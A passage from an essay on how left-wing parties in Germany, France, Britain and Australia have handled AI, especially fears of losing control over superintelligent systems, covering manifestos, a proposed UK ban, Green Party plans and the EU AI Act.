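German left-wing parties have said less about loss of control than one might expect from their voters' fears. Kayser-Bril, who set out to explain why left-wing parties don't champion generative AI, found that they barely campaigned on its benefits either. In 2024 the Social Democrats said that gains from digital productivity should shorten working hours, but their 2025 platform omitted this promise. Die Linke, the socialist party to their left, said in 2025 that people should share the benefits of AI and automation fairly, but only at the very end of a 60-page manifesto.

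Tobias Woelki, a Die Linke politician who specialises in digital issues, told Kayser-Bril that the party had concentrated on discrimination, surveillance and management by algorithm because they were more tangible. Over the previous two years it had also begun to talk about ownership and power. These concerns are mostly those of AI ethics, with some socialist ideas. Kayser-Bril's account does not mention machines escaping human control.

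Kayser-Bril thinks the parties are right to be unenthusiastic, partly because European productivity has declined since 2020. That is weak evidence about generative AI, since ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022 and Europe went through a pandemic and an energy crisis over the same period.

The French left seems to have had similar priorities in 2025. Just before the Paris AI summit in February, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net helped launch Hiatus, a coalition that opposed the spread of AI because of its effects on rights, work and the environment. No large French left-wing party seems to have made preventing loss of control over AI a main demand that year.

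### Britain's argument over superintelligence

British politicians have talked about loss of control more openly than American ones, and the topic did not start on the left. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and set up the government's AI Safety Institute. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them by the end of 2025. In the meantime, it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. A Republican administration in Washington made a similar change a few months later.

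Pressure for stricter rules came largely from Labour's own side. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for a law against pursuing superintelligence, enforced by the AI Security Institute. The contributor wanted to leave specialised AI tools alone and cited support from more than 100 parliamentarians in several parties. By September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a bill to ban superintelligent systems. According to *Green Party plan to curb tech giants after warning of AI* (Brown, 2026), Sobel belongs to a group close to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and told Sky News that about 50 colleagues supported the bill. Darren Jones, a former minister, wanted an international treaty.

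Burnham at first spoke only of "risks to national security". By 4 December he was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, as PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reports. A centre-left leader was then voicing the central worry of AI safety, though a warning commits him to much less than a ban would. Bills from ordinary MPs such as Sobel rarely become law unless the government supports them.

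The Greens, who are to Labour's left, have approached AI differently. When they adopted an AI policy in 2023, the councillor who helped write it warned about "jobs and livelihoods" and people's ownership of their creative work (North Lancs Green Party, *Councillor Jack Lenox's AI motion passes at Green Party Conference*, 2023). In August 2026, during a drought, their leader, Zack Polanski, called for a pause on new data centres and accused Labour of putting "AI tech billionaires" ahead of communities short of water (Sheera, *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres*, 2026).

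Two weeks later the Greens published a five-point plan. Brown reports that they brought the announcement forward because of the extinction warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. The plan proposes a worldwide body to regulate AI development, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, protections for workers, public money for AI that serves the public good, and British AI infrastructure to end reliance on American technology.

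The warnings seem to have affected the timing of this plan more than its contents. Only the worldwide body clearly relates to the risk of a superintelligence escaping control, and the Greens said little about what it would do. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, agreed that AI needed regulation but called the plan "a hodge-podge of buzzwords". The infrastructure would presumably need data centres, but the party wants to halt their approval. By the end of October, the Greens had returned to the subject of corporate power. *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’ over AI* (Barber, 2026) covers their complaint about ministers, who had held 84 percent of their meetings on data centres with businesses or trade associations.

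### Why other countries might differ

Having more parties may make AI less of a test of party loyalty. An American who distrusts the Democrats has one large alternative, the Republicans, whose president calls AI risk a hoax. A German who dislikes the Greens can choose among several other parties without opposing everything the Greens support. But multiparty systems can still polarise. The far-right Alternative for Germany has made opposition to climate policy a large part of its appeal, and it could do the same with AI.

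The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves politicians in Germany and France less to argue about, because it already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice names loss of control as one of them. A British MP who wants such rules has to demand a new law, while a German Social Democrat can support the existing one without campaigning on the subject. This might explain why the topic is more prominent in Britain. It can't explain public preferences, though, because British and German respondents favored safety almost equally in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. In the 2023 survey, 48 percent of German voters who strongly feared losing control of AI thought the planned EU law was not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly rejected the fear.

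Because the leading AI companies are American-owned, both left and right in other countries have a reason to object to them. The left can attack foreign billionaires, and the right can defend national independence. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people's feelings about a country may "contaminate" their view of its technology, although they did not test this. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) calls for Britain to strengthen its "tech sovereignty" through national strengths and alliances. That argument can lead a government to build more AI as easily as to restrict it.

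Foreign ownership also limits what a government can do. According to the *Financial Times*, as cited by Brown, Anthropic withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute. A British ban would not have stopped Anthropic from training that model in San Francisco, so British politicians have good reason to ask for treaties.

Governments become more cautious about regulating AI when the company is their own. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the AI Act should leave general-purpose models to self-regulation. France hoped to protect the start-up Mistral, and Germany had a smaller start-up, Aleph Alpha. Germany had a Social Democratic chancellor and a Green economy minister at the time. Their position resembled that of the California Democrats who opposed SB 1047.

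A party's position on AI may depend as much on whether it holds office as on whether its country has leading AI companies. Australia has no leading AI developer, but its Labor government welcomed Dario Amodei in the spring of 2026 and signed a memorandum with Anthropic, hoping that AI would raise productivity. In *I have always seen myself as 'progressive'*, published in *The Guardian*, Lewis (2026) objected that artists, parents and the unions at the core of Labor's support were worried. Lewis, whose firm has done research for the party, wanted to slow AI down and pointed to Sanders as an example. He feared that if AI destroyed enough jobs, a populist party would benefit. That party would probably be One Nation, which is on the right.
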